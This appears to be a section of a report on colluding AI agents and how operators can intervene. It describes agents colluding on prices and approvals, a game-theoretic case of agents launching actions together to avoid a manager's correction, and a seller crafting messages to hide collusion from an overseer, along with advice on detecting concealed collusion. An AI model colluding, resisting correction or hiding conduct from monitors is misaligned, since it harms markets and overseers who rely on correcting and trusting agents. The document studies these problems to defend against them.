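Wiping the agents' memories may achieve nothing if past trades are still on public record. Cahyono piloted the same design in a version of the auction run by Agrawal and colleagues, and sellers with wiped memories read the list of past trades and matched the last price. In a pilot of the two-seller pricing game, new sellers started out above the monopoly price, so replacing one seller raised prices. Neither pilot could test whether collusion persists, because new agents didn't compete to begin with, but both suggest that a host can't count on a new agent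 to compete.

### Removing the cause

In the most effective intervention, Cahyono told the pairs that the character limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs. This didn't change the agents, their memories or the reward. To check whether agents were accepting their partner's work out of habit, Cahyono secretly made one agent's work faulty. The other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

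Some conflicts have causes that are just as easy to remove. The fight on Anthropic's shared server would probably have ended as soon as someone in charge chose a language. The cause of price-fixing is harder to remove because the operator would have to redesign the market.

It is also debatable whether these agents were colluding in a harmful sense. They broke a rule that nobody could follow and still get any work approved, and a sensible employee might have done the same. Nobody has tested this on price-fixing, so we don't know whether agents would hold on to a price agreement they know is illegal more or less firmly than to a workaround they consider reasonable. Cahyono also selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and slower pairs might give up colluding more easily. In a pilot with database questions, GPT-6-Luna colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the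 reward had stopped.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Strong measures such as a shutdown work only if the agents don't prevent them. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents may resist correction even if each member would accept it when alone.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is really worth but sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that is unsure of the action's value benefits from waiting, because the person will probably block a bad action. If the agent's estimate has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is, a lone agent waits when

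$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, it waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose agents A and B each control one advertising campaign, and the same manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times A's plus 0.6 times B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. On its own, either agent would wait rather than launch, because it values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. Together, they expect the following values, with A's first.

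| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| A waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Whatever B does, A does better by launching. If A waited while B launched, the manager could run B's campaign alone, and A expects that campaign to lose money. B can work out that A will launch, so it prefers to launch too. Neither asks the manager, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

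If neither agent's action affects the value of the other's, their joint value is the sum of the two, and agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. A firm could get closer to this independence by giving each campaign its own budget. Whether agents wait can also depend on what they expect of each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond describe two nations' cyber-defence systems that each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Either outcome is stable, so each system waits only if it expects the other to.

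This result is mathematical, and the study included no tests on language models. In the advertising example, the margins are tiny, the agents can't talk to each other, and they can launch over the manager's objection. An operator can remove that last condition by making sure it can stop the agents without their consent, for instance by cutting off their passwords and payments. It should also test its stop button on the whole group, since testing each agent alone could miss the problem.

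### How much human attention interventions take

Staff time is the part of $K$ that grows fastest as a company adds agents. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent itself got better over those months, so the drop in interventions may not have caused the higher success rate.

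Even at 3.3 interventions per session, a company that runs 100 agents for four sessions a day would need 110 hours of work a day, or about 14 full-time people, if each intervention took five minutes. These figures come from single agents doing ordinary work, and a dispute between several agents would probably take longer to sort out.

People also have to notice a problem before they can intervene. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted agent work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. Longer runs and fewer approvals require less attention, but they also give a conflict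 more time to develop before anyone looks. Automatic halts can stop a conflict in the meantime, though somebody still has to decide when to restart the agents.

When reviewers are fully booked, the cost of a review includes both their wages and the savings lost by leaving another case unchecked. Suppose a team can check 40 cases a day and has 200. If it checks a case that would save \$100 on average instead of one that would save \$600, it gives up \$600 in expected savings to gain \$100. The operator should therefore rank cases by expected savings per minute of review rather than take them in the order they arrive.

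### Agents that learn to hide

Punishing visible collusion may make collusion harder to see. One seller in the double auction knew that an overseer read its messages, and planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Anderson argues that adding another AI system to grade agents' conduct won't solve the problem as long as bad conduct still earns a high reward. Training would then push agents to misbehave more subtly, or even to collude in hiding their misbehavior.

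Agents don't always hide what they do, though. Cahyono had an auditor ask colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if they admitted that it hadn't. The agents had accepted the work in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet they answered the auditor truthfully all 60 times. An operator that suspects collusion can therefore start by asking the agents, which costs almost nothing. The test used one model with ten histories, and none of the agents had been repeatedly punished for honest answers.

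Concealment also reduces how much harm an intervention prevents across a whole market. Suppose reading logs exposes 60 percent of colluding pairs and the operator's response prevents 80 percent of the harm from each exposed pair. The intervention then prevents 48 percent of all the harm. If agents learn to keep their agreements out of the logs and reading exposes only 10 percent of pairs, the same response prevents 8 percent.

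The operator can check whether agents are hiding collusion by keeping one detection method, such as an occasional comparison of prices across markets, separate from all penalties. If that method keeps finding collusion while the logs show less of it, the agents are probably hiding it. The operator has to leave unpunished some of the collusion that only this method finds, because punishing it would give agents a reason to evade this method too.
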